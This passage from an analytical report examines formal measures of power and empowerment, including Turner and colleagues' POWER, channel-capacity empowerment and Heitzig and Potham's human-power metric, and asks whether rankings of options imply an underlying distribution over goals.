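Turner and colleagues describe the world as a set of *states*. At each step, an agent takes an action, moves to a new state (perhaps partly by chance) and receives a reward that depends on the state. A goal is a rule R that assigns a reward to every state. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Let V*(s, R) be the highest discounted total that the agent can expect if it starts in state s with goal R. Then

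POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over goals R drawn from D, of [V*(s, R) − R(s)].

D is the goal distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and cannot control the first reward. The discounts on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1.

This scaling also lets us treat each course of action as a lottery over states. Each state's probability is the sum of the scaled discounts for the steps the agent spends there, and these probabilities sum to 1. The lottery's expected reward under R is the value of that course of action. A position is therefore a menu of lotteries, each R is an expected-utility taste, and POWER averages the value of the best lottery over the tastes. This is an additive representation with positive weights in the sense of Dekel and colleagues, so a ranking by POWER satisfies independence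 and monotonicity.

We can't calculate POWER until we have chosen D. Turner and colleagues often use a distribution that draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Under this distribution, if an agent can go straight to any of k states and stay there, its POWER is the expected highest value among k draws, which is k/(k + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 at a dead end, 2/3 with a choice between two lasting states, and 3/4 with a choice among three.

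Under this distribution, POWER ranks such menus by how many options they contain, so painting half the buses blue raises the bus town's POWER from 1/2 to 2/3. We can prevent this by choosing a D in which red and blue buses always receive the same reward. A menu with both buses then has POWER 1/2, while a menu with the train and one bus has 2/3. The decision about whether colour matters is now part of the goal distribution, so a critic can examine it.

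In their main results, Turner and colleagues try to avoid choosing D. They take any D and form all the distributions they can get from it by exchanging the states' rewards. One state has more POWER than another "for most" distributions if at least as many of these distributions give it more POWER as give it less. They prove that this holds whenever the first state's options include a copy of the second's, ignoring options that are never uniquely best. The copy must come from swapping states in pairs, which avoids the cycles that undermined Tarsney's claims about relabelling.

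These theorems hold for every D, but "most" still involves a count. The paper notes in a footnote that treating the comparisons as votes gives each rearranged distribution equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice. The count depends on the list of states in the same way as before. Suppose we start with the goal of taking the train and rearrange the rewards in every possible way. With one kind of bus, this gives two goals, and each town is better for one of them. With two colours of bus, it gives three goals, and the bus town is better for two of them.

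Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, no longer assume that the agent finds the best course of action. Their result requires only that rearranging the settings of the agent's decision procedure can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. In an example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Each utility function that makes dying best has two rearranged versions that make surviving best. Turner and Tadepalli count settings instead of goals, but the 2-to-1 ratio depends on listing the cherry and the apple as separate outcomes.

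The axioms may also fail to apply when an agent follows a policy that isn't optimal for its goal. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the policy an agent would actually follow for each goal. In one example, the agent has learned how to reach both outcomes available from one state but only one of the three available from another. With uniform rewards, the first state's POWER is 2/3 under both definitions, while the second's falls from 3/4 to 1/2 under the new one. The axioms still apply if we list only outcomes that the agent knows how to reach. They may not apply if a longer list leads the agent to choose badly, because adding an option can then lower a position's value.

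### Empowerment without noise

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. As Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, explain, it is the *channel capacity* between an agent's actions and the states that result. Engineers use the same quantity to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. Imagine an observer who sees only the result and tries to work out which action the agent took. We measure the observer's uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Empowerment is the largest average amount of information that the result can provide about the action, if the agent takes its actions with whatever frequencies make this amount largest:

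E(A) = the maximum, over frequencies of the actions in A, of [H(result) − average H(result, given the action)].

Here H is *entropy*, the sum of −p × log₂ p over the possible results.

If chance plays no part, each action has a definite result and the second term is zero. The remaining term is largest when the agent produces every reachable result equally often, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable results. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the order, so in this case empowerment ranks menus exactly as counting does, and the same goal distributions fit it.

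The two measures differ if we also use them to judge gambles. In Nehring's framework, consider a gamble that gives a three-outcome menu with chance q and a one-outcome menu otherwise. The value of q that makes this gamble as good as a two-outcome menu gives the weight of a two-outcome goal, which either of two outcomes would satisfy.

| | Count | Empowerment, in bits | POWER, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
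| One outcome | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two outcomes | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Three outcomes | 3 | 1.585 | 3/4 |
| Value of q | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Weight of a two-outcome goal, if a one-outcome goal has weight 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |

Three committees that used these measures would agree about every menu of outcomes that are certain. But when they compared gambles, they would act as if they disagreed about how often people have an acceptable second choice.

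Even without noise, anyone measuring empowerment must choose how many steps ahead to look. Turner and colleagues show that an agent's empowerment n steps ahead can depend on whether n is even or odd, however large n is. They also give two positions with equal empowerment at every n, even though only one lets the agent choose an early state and a later one independently. In the other, the early choice fixes the later state.

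### Empowerment with two noisy outcomes

When actions have uncertain outcomes, empowerment and counting give different results. The examples below are original to this report.

Suppose a province will either get a hospital or not, and each governor has two possible actions. Governor Dale can make the probability of a hospital 0 or 0.5, and Governor Elm can make it 0.25 or 0.75.

Dale's result is most informative about which action he took if he takes the second action 40 per cent of the time. The hospital then gets built 20 per cent of the time, so the result has an entropy of 0.722 bits. The first action leaves no uncertainty about the result and the second leaves one bit, for an average of 0.4 bits, so Dale's empowerment is 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits. Elm's result is most informative if he takes his actions equally often. The result then has an entropy of 1 bit and each action leaves 0.811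 bits of uncertainty, so his empowerment is 0.189 bits.

Could this ranking come from a weighted sum over expected-utility goals? With two outcomes there are only two such goals, to have the hospital and not to have it. If their weights are α and β, then, apart from a constant,

V(A) = α × (highest chance of a hospital) + β × (highest chance of no hospital).

An agent with only one action has zero empowerment, whatever that action does, because the observer already knows what the agent did. All one-action menus therefore tie. V is the same for all of them only if α = β, since otherwise it would change with the action's chance of producing a hospital. But with equal weights, Dale scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and Elm scores 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so they tie even though Dale has much more empowerment. Therefore, no additive representation with expected-utility goals can fit empowerment, even with negative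 weights.

A direct example also shows that independence fails. Suppose two menus each contain one action, and the hospital's chance is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Both menus have zero empowerment, so independence requires that mixing either one evenly with Elm's menu give the same empowerment. Mixing in the first changes Elm's chances to 0.375 and 0.625, and his empowerment is 0.046. Mixing in the second changes them to 0.25 and 0.5, and his empowerment is 0.049.

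If governors are equally likely to want the hospital or not, Dale and Elm both succeed three times out of four. Empowerment ranks Dale higher because he can prevent the hospital with certainty, and an observer learns more from a certain result. Empowerment therefore counts reliability beyond its effect on the success rate. With two outcomes it still has an ordinal representation, because raising the highest chance of either outcome always raises empowerment.

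### Empowerment with three noisy outcomes

A third outcome rules out the ordinal representation as well. To check this, we can use the fact that a new action increases empowerment if and only if its *divergence* is greater than the agent's present empowerment. The divergence is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over the results, where p is a result's probability under the new action and q is its overall probability when the agent uses its existing actions with the most informative frequencies. It measures how much the new action's results differ from the usual ones.

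Suppose a governor can guarantee either a railway or a hospital, so her empowerment is 1 bit. She then gains a third action, which produces a railway with probability 3/7, a hospital with probability 3/7 and a dam with probability 1/7. A dam was impossible before, so the new action's divergence is infinite and her empowerment must rise. It rises only to about 1.0006 bits, because the new action is usually hard to tell from the other two by its outcome.

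Now suppose that 30 per cent of the time, whatever the governor does, the national government cancels her plan and picks one of the three projects at random. This mixes each of her actions 70:30 with the uniform lottery.

| Action | Railway | Hospital | Dam | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.447 |
| Hospital | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.447 |
| New action | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.064 |

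With the first two actions, the governor's empowerment is 0.447 bits. The new action's divergence is far below this, so adding it leaves empowerment unchanged. The longer menu was strictly better before the mixing, but the two menus tie afterward, which violates weak independence. Any ordinal representation with expected-utility tastes would satisfy this axiom, because if the longer menu is strictly better, its best value must be higher under some taste, and it will still be higher after the mixing.

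Empowerment does not reflect a real gain here. The new action raises the highest achievable chance of a dam from 0.1 to 0.2, so a governor who wanted a dam would choose it.

Empowerment also violates Kreps's consistency axiom, so allowing other kinds of taste doesn't avoid the problem. As an example, we can give the same governor, with her noisy railway and noisy hospital, the added option of a fair toss between the two projects that no one can cancel.

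| Menu | Empowerment without the toss | Empowerment with the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy railway, noisy hospital | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| Noisy railway, noisy hospital, guaranteed dam | 0.988 | 1 |

The toss is worth nothing on the shorter menu. On the longer menu, the toss lets the governor rule out a dam. An observer can therefore always tell the toss from the action that guarantees a dam, and these two actions alone provide a full bit. No strictly increasing aggregator can reproduce this pattern, whatever the tastes.

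The ranking of menus by empowerment is complete, transitive and continuous. It also satisfies indifference to randomization, because an action that mixes two others is never more distinctive than both of them. By Theorem 1 of Dekel and colleagues, the ranking therefore still has the weak representation, with an essentially unique set of expected-utility tastes.

With three or more outcomes, that set effectively contains every expected-utility goal except total indifference. To show this, we can start with the menu of all lotteries whose divergence from the uniform lottery is below some small limit. The boundary of this menu has no corners or flat edges. For any goal, we can find the best lottery in the menu and add another just beyond it. Empowerment rises, but only that goal and goals very similar to it gain. The set must therefore include the goal itself or others as close to it as we like.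 So the theorem does represent empowerment in terms of goals, even though the measure mentions none, but the representation uses effectively all goals and provides no weights that could serve as probabilities.

### A measure that rewards reliability

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed that AI systems should maximize a measure of human power that covers a wide variety of possible goals. In their 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. They define a goal as a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The person's *capability* for that goal, C, is the probability that she will reach it, discounted for delay and based on a model of how people with that goal behave. Her power is

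I = log₂ of the sum, over all goals on the list, of C^ζ, where ζ is greater than 1.

This form follows from axioms. If two positions are equally good for a goal, that goal must not affect the comparison between them, which leads to a sum with a separate term for each goal. A *neutrality* axiom requires every goal on the list to be treated the same. A preference for reliability requires power to rise when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so each term must rise faster than C. Discounting every capability equally must not change the ranking, so the terms are powers of C. Power must also add up across unrelated situations, which requires the logarithm.

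Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. If people choose the best action for each goal and delay doesn't matter, this setting ranks positions by the sum of squared success chances. That rule violated independence in the discussion of Dekel and colleagues' axioms. Heitzig and Potham also prove that with ζ = 1, one goal per final outcome and perfectly rational choice, their measure is never lower than empowerment. Dale and Elm illustrate both points.

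| Measure | Dale | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of summed chances (ζ = 1) | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Empowerment | 0.322 | 0.189 |
| Logarithm of summed squares (ζ = 2) | 0.322 | 0.170 |

Setting ζ to 1 would rank positions by expected success at an equally weighted list of goals, and so would satisfy independence. Heitzig and Potham exclude this case because they think a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses.

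Unlike empowerment, Heitzig and Potham's measure satisfies Kreps's axioms if people choose the best action for each goal. A defender of the argument about power could therefore describe the measure as an average over equally likely goals, in which a chance C of success is worth C². But the equal weights come from the neutrality axiom, and Heitzig and Potham did not intend them as probabilities. They designed the measure so that an AI system could use it without forming beliefs about what people want.

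The system needs a list of possible goals, which its axioms only partly determine. They require every state to belong to at least one goal. A list with one goal for the train and one for any bus meets this condition, and so does a list with separate goals for the train, red buses and blue buses. If one resident can take either colour of bus but not the train, and another can take only the train, they have equal power under the first list, but the bus rider has one bit more under the second.

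## Does an as-if distribution show that the idea of power contains one?

By Kreps's theorem, any ranking that obeys his axioms on a finite list of outcomes fits some goal distribution, even if the ranking has nothing to do with goals. Suppose someone has three stones that weigh 1, 2 and 4 kilograms, and ranks every bag she can fill with them by weight. Adding a stone always makes a bag heavier, so her ranking is monotone and satisfies the consistency axiom. For an additive representation, we can give each stone a goal that only it satisfies, with probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The chance that a bag satisfies a randomly drawn goal is then its weight in kilograms divided by 7. Someone who was unsure which stone she would want, and assigned the stones these probabilities, would therefore rank the bags in the same order.

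Nobody would conclude that the idea of weight contains a distribution over goals. If the idea of power contains one, we need more than a representation to show it. When the argument about power calls a distribution "implicit" in a ranking, the word could mean any of these things:

- *Reproduction*: some goal distribution produces the same ranking.
- *Explanation*: the person has a view about how probable the goals are, and this view is why she ranks positions as she does.
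- *Commitment*: however she arrived at the ranking, she would be inconsistent if she accepted it and rejected the distribution.

The theorems show that a distribution over goals can reproduce the ranking. The third step of the argument is that the ranking *contains* a distribution, which is interesting only if it means that the distribution explains the ranking or that accepting the ranking commits someone to the distribution.

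### What the economists claimed

Kreps called his approach descriptive, and he didn't claim that the chooser would recognise the representation as her own reasoning. He advised anyone who wants flexibility to identify the uncertainty she perceives. She would hardly need that advice if her ranking of menus had already revealed that uncertainty.

Dekel and colleagues had in mind a person who knows that her picture of the future is incomplete. An official about to take over an unfamiliar province may expect it to have needs that she can't yet name. She can't list the events that might occur, but perhaps she can list how much she might come to want each project. The representation describes her as if she had such a list. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether she really has one. Their model could be literally true of her, or it could describe the behaviour of someone who can't imagine the situations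 she might face.

Dekel and colleagues add that this matters for contracts. The economists Maskin and Tirole had argued that if everyone knows all the possible payoffs, it makes no difference that nobody can describe the physical events behind them. Their proof relies on a procedure that the parties can use once they know the payoffs. Dekel and colleagues doubt that the procedure would work for people who only act as if they knew the payoffs.

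Two of the three economists, Dekel and Lipman (2010), later distinguished a model's predictions from its story, the informal account of what goes on in the person's head, in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*. A plausible story can give us more confidence in the predictions, but its plausibility can't confirm or refute them. Several stories may also fit the same behaviour.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation, the mildly tempted dieter rated salad at 3, a burger at 1 and a menu with both at 2, because having to resist the burger lowers the value by 1. In Dekel and Lipman's model, people never resist temptation but are unsure whether they will feel it. If the dieter has an even chance of being tempted, the menu with both is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1, which is also 2. Only the second model uses a probability, but both give the same ranking of the three menus, so we can't tell from her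 ranking which model explains it.

Dekel and Lipman are also willing to use probabilities that they know differ from the person's beliefs. Suppose someone's choices fit a model in which two states have probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 and money is worth the same in both. A psychologist then discovers that the person considers the states equally likely and values money three times as much in the second. Dekel and Lipman would keep the original model, because economists have convenient results about risk that hold only when utility is state-independent. This policy is reasonable for predicting choices, but someone who follows it can't also claim to have found out what the person believes.

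### From a ranking to a state of mind

Philosophers have disagreed for years about whether theorems like Savage's show what people believe. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that they don't. We could represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but this gives no reason to think it is one.

In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes is an expected-utility maximizer until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but somehow leaves his preferences the same. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem would still give Holmes his old probabilities and utilities, because it uses only his preferences.

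To infer from the representation what Holmes believes and wants, we need a further premise. Meacham and Weisberg call it *Representation Accuracy*: if a unique probability function and a unique utility function represent someone's preferences, those functions describe what she believes and wants. They argue that if this is a claim about human psychology, we lack evidence for it, because real people regularly break the axioms. For example, many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We have never studied people whose preferences satisfy every axiom, so we don't know how they think. If the premise instead defines "belief", it can't be false, but we have no reason to think that belief in this new sense is what we wanted to know about. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also sees nothing in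 these theorems to show that the probabilities they construct must be the person's own degrees of belief.

This criticism is aimed at theorems about expected utility, which give a nearly unique representation. The argument about power is weaker, because Representation Accuracy applies only when the probabilities are unique, and a ranking of menus doesn't separate the probability of each goal from how much is at stake under it. So even someone who accepts Representation Accuracy for bets can't use it to infer from a woman's ranking of menus how common she thinks each goal is.

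If a defender proposed a similar premise about the *list* of goals, it would be false of the person who believed that all governors want only to know in advance what will be built. The list is unique when menus contain lotteries and every goal is an expected-utility taste, but the one that fits her ranking consists of three other goals.

Fixing the stakes wouldn't settle the matter either. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences that fit ordinary probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume the expected-utility framework. An undated draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, works through his example by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. Suppose a quarter of governors want a railway and the rest want a hospital, with equal stakes. The new numbers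 are 3.25 and 7.75. They add up to 11, although the number for "railway or hospital" is 9 × 1 + 1 = 10, so they aren't probabilities on any scale. We now change the rule for valuing menus. Under each goal, we multiply the best value by the new number and then subtract the best value once:

(3.25 − 1) × best for railway + (7.75 − 1) × best for hospital = 9 × (0.25 × best for railway + 0.75 × best for hospital).

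The result is always nine times the old value, so the ranking stays the same. Do these numbers represent a different belief, or the same belief in a different notation? The draft distinguishes *constructivists*, for whom probabilities only describe patterns in a person's preferences, from *realists*, for whom they stand for something in her mind that helps cause those preferences. On the realism it favours, Zynda's numbers are a change of notation, much like a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but a trade between probabilities and stakes is not.

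Neither view helps the argument about power. The three people in the earlier example disagreed about how many governors want a railway but agreed about every menu. For a constructivist, there is no real difference between them, so each distribution is only another way to describe the ranking they share. For a realist, they hold different beliefs, but we can't tell from the ranking who holds which.

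The best reply to Meacham and Weisberg comes from *functionalists*, who hold that a belief is whatever plays a certain role in a person's thought and action. *Interpretivists*, who hold that people have whatever beliefs the best overall interpretation of their behaviour assigns them, can reply similarly. Both can reject the Holmes story on the grounds that if a man consistently protects Adler, nothing could make it true that he wants her harmed. On these views, a person who behaves in every respect as though most governors want a hospital does think so, and the theorem leaves out no further fact about what that person thinks.

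Meacham and Weisberg answer that beliefs are connected to much more than preferences. People who know that cockroaches are harmless will still leave the room to avoid touching one, so fear can make a person act as if she believed otherwise. A functionalist can accept this and define a belief by its links to fear, surprise, memory and conversation as well as to preference. But a ranking of menus is then only a small part of the evidence for what someone believes. Suppose a woman's ranking gives the hospital goal three times the weight of the railway goal, but she would bet at even odds on which project the next governor will choose, and neither choice would surprise her. A functionalist would probably conclude that she thinks the goals are equally common and that the hospital matters more.

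### Must she accept the distribution?

The defender could drop the psychological claim and argue instead that the woman *ought* to accept the distribution, whatever she now believes. Meacham and Weisberg examine the same move in the case of Savage's theorem. If our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, then we ought to have preferences that *some* expected-utility maximizer could have, but it doesn't follow that we ought to maximize our *own* expected utility. In their example, drinking a glass of fine whisky would give Jones more expected utility than anything else he could do. He can prefer to pour it down the sink and still satisfy the axioms, as long as a consistent puritan could have the same preferences.

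We also gain little by concluding only that the woman ought to rank positions *as if* she had a goal distribution. As Meacham and Weisberg point out, an "as if" conclusion adds no requirement beyond the axioms we started with. A woman who already accepts the axioms therefore takes on no new obligation when she learns the theorem. Dekel and Lipman would say that the theorem still teaches us something, because it ensures that the axioms are *all* that the model implies about choice. This is useful to anyone who wants to test the model.

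If a ranking of posts by power commits someone to a distribution over goals, evidence against the distribution should also be evidence against the ranking. Suppose the woman ranks a post that guarantees a railway as equal in power to one that guarantees a hospital, and ranks a post that offers a choice between them above both. If the stakes are equal, this ranking fits a belief that half of all governors want each project. A survey then shows that nine in ten governors want a railway. If she ranks posts by how often their holders will get what they want, she has to move the railway post above the hospital post. But if she ranks them by what their holders can do, she can accept the survey and keep her ranking, because each of the two posts still lets its holder build exactly one project. In that case, her ranking never committed her to the distribution.

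The philosopher David Christensen tried to repair the argument for bets by replacing Representation Accuracy with a rule of rationality. As Meacham and Weisberg report the rule, someone who is more confident of one event than another ought to prefer winning a desirable prize if the first happens to winning it if the second does. They object that the rule constrains only the order of a person's degrees of belief, so many sets of numbers other than probabilities satisfy it.

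A similar rule for power might be that the hospital post is more powerful if more governors want a hospital than a railway. This rule would connect the woman's beliefs to her ranking, so she would have to revise the ranking because of the survey. But she would have no reason to accept the rule unless she already thought of power as expected success, with equal stakes for every goal.

If she says that being able to build a hospital adds to a governor's power *only* because some governor might want one, she has to accept that wanting a hospital is among the goals that count. She doesn't have to accept any probabilities for those goals. Even the first commitment depends on her reason for counting the hospital, and economists who study freedom disagree about whether that is the only possible reason.

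### Choice valued for itself

In his 1995 essay on freedom and flexibility, Arrow thought that extra options matter because future preferences are uncertain. If we knew what a person would want, she would lose nothing when we took away her other options. To explain why losing them matters, we have to suppose that she might have wanted one of them. This is why his measure of freedom gives each possible preference a probability. If he is right, and the same is true of power, then anyone who thinks clearly about power ranks positions *because* of a view about goals.

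Sen thought that choosing can also be valuable in itself. His best-known example compares a man who fasts with a man who starves. Both go without food, but only the first could have eaten. The option of eating makes a difference to him even if he is certain not to take it, because without it he couldn't be fasting.

Puppe turned a related idea into an axiom in 1996, proposing that every menu contains at least one option whose removal would reduce the person's freedom. Suppose a governor can run a railway along either bank of a river, and the two routes serve every goal equally well. In a ranking by expected best choice, having either route alone is as good as having both, but by Puppe's axiom there is at least one route whose loss would make him less free.

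The theorems use only a person's ranking, so whether they apply to her doesn't depend on her reasons for it. This is true even if she agrees with Sen and Puppe and her reasons have nothing to do with uncertainty. For example, a woman might be certain that every governor would rather build a railway than a hospital, and a hospital rather than a dam. She rates the three projects at 3, 2 and 1. She gives a position the rating of its best project, and adds 0.5 if its holder has at least two projects to choose from, because she thinks that deciding for oneself is worth something.

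Her ranking satisfies both of Kreps's axioms. His method produces four relevant goals, and with the right weights they match her ratings exactly.

| Menu | Her rating | Railway only (weight 1) | Railway or dam (weight 0.5) | Railway or hospital (weight 1.5) | Hospital or dam (weight 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Hospital | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Dam | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
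| Hospital, dam | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Railway and at least one other | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A hospital or a dam would satisfy the last goal, but a railway would not. With equal stakes, this goal has 0.5/3.5 of the total weight, so the woman ranks positions as if one governor in seven had no use for a railway, although she is certain that no such governor exists. The representation includes the goal only because it has no other way to account for the value she puts on choosing. Even if she also ranks gambles between menus by their average rating, we couldn't discover the mistake, because each menu gets the same number under both rules.

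The same thing can happen with lotteries on the menu. A woman might measure a governor's control over the hospital by the highest chance of a hospital that he can bring about, minus the lowest. If he can't affect the chance at all, his control is zero. The lowest chance of a hospital is 1 minus the highest chance of no hospital, so

control = (highest chance of a hospital) + (highest chance of no hospital) − 1.

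This is an additive representation with two equally weighted goals, having the hospital and not having it. By Dekel and colleagues' theorem, no other list of relevant expected-utility goals fits her ranking. Yet she may be sure that every governor would build the hospital if he could. She thinks a governor who could refuse has more power over the matter than one who couldn't, just as someone who fasts has more power over his hunger than someone who starves.

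In both examples, a goal distribution reproduces the ranking without explaining it. This also limits what we can infer when someone ranks menus by number of outcomes. A goal distribution can reproduce that ranking only if every outcome, however trivial, is somebody's favourite. But a person may count outcomes because she thinks every option extends what the holder can do, without believing that anyone would ever choose a new set of stamps.

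The theorems apply to someone who values choice for itself unless her ranking breaks an axiom. If she thinks that a choice has value only when the options are different enough, for instance, she may rank trams, buses and trains in the way that broke the consistency axiom. A ranking based on Arrow's reasons can break an axiom too. The governor who had to pay for a study before she knew what her province needed was uncertain in the way Arrow had in mind, and her ranking also broke the consistency axiom.

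She could also count "going without food when food was available" and "going without food when there was none" as separate outcomes, which is close to what Sen's example suggests. The fasting man's menu then no longer contains the starving man's, so monotonicity doesn't rank the two. Kreps's theorem also needs a ranking of every menu that can be formed from the outcomes, including the one that contains only "going without food when food was available". Nobody could face that menu, because a man with no other option had no food available.

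If we take this way out and describe every outcome together with the options the person turned down, no real menu contains another, and the axioms no longer rule out any ranking of real positions. We couldn't even use them to criticise someone who thought a governor loses power when he gains the ability to build a hospital.
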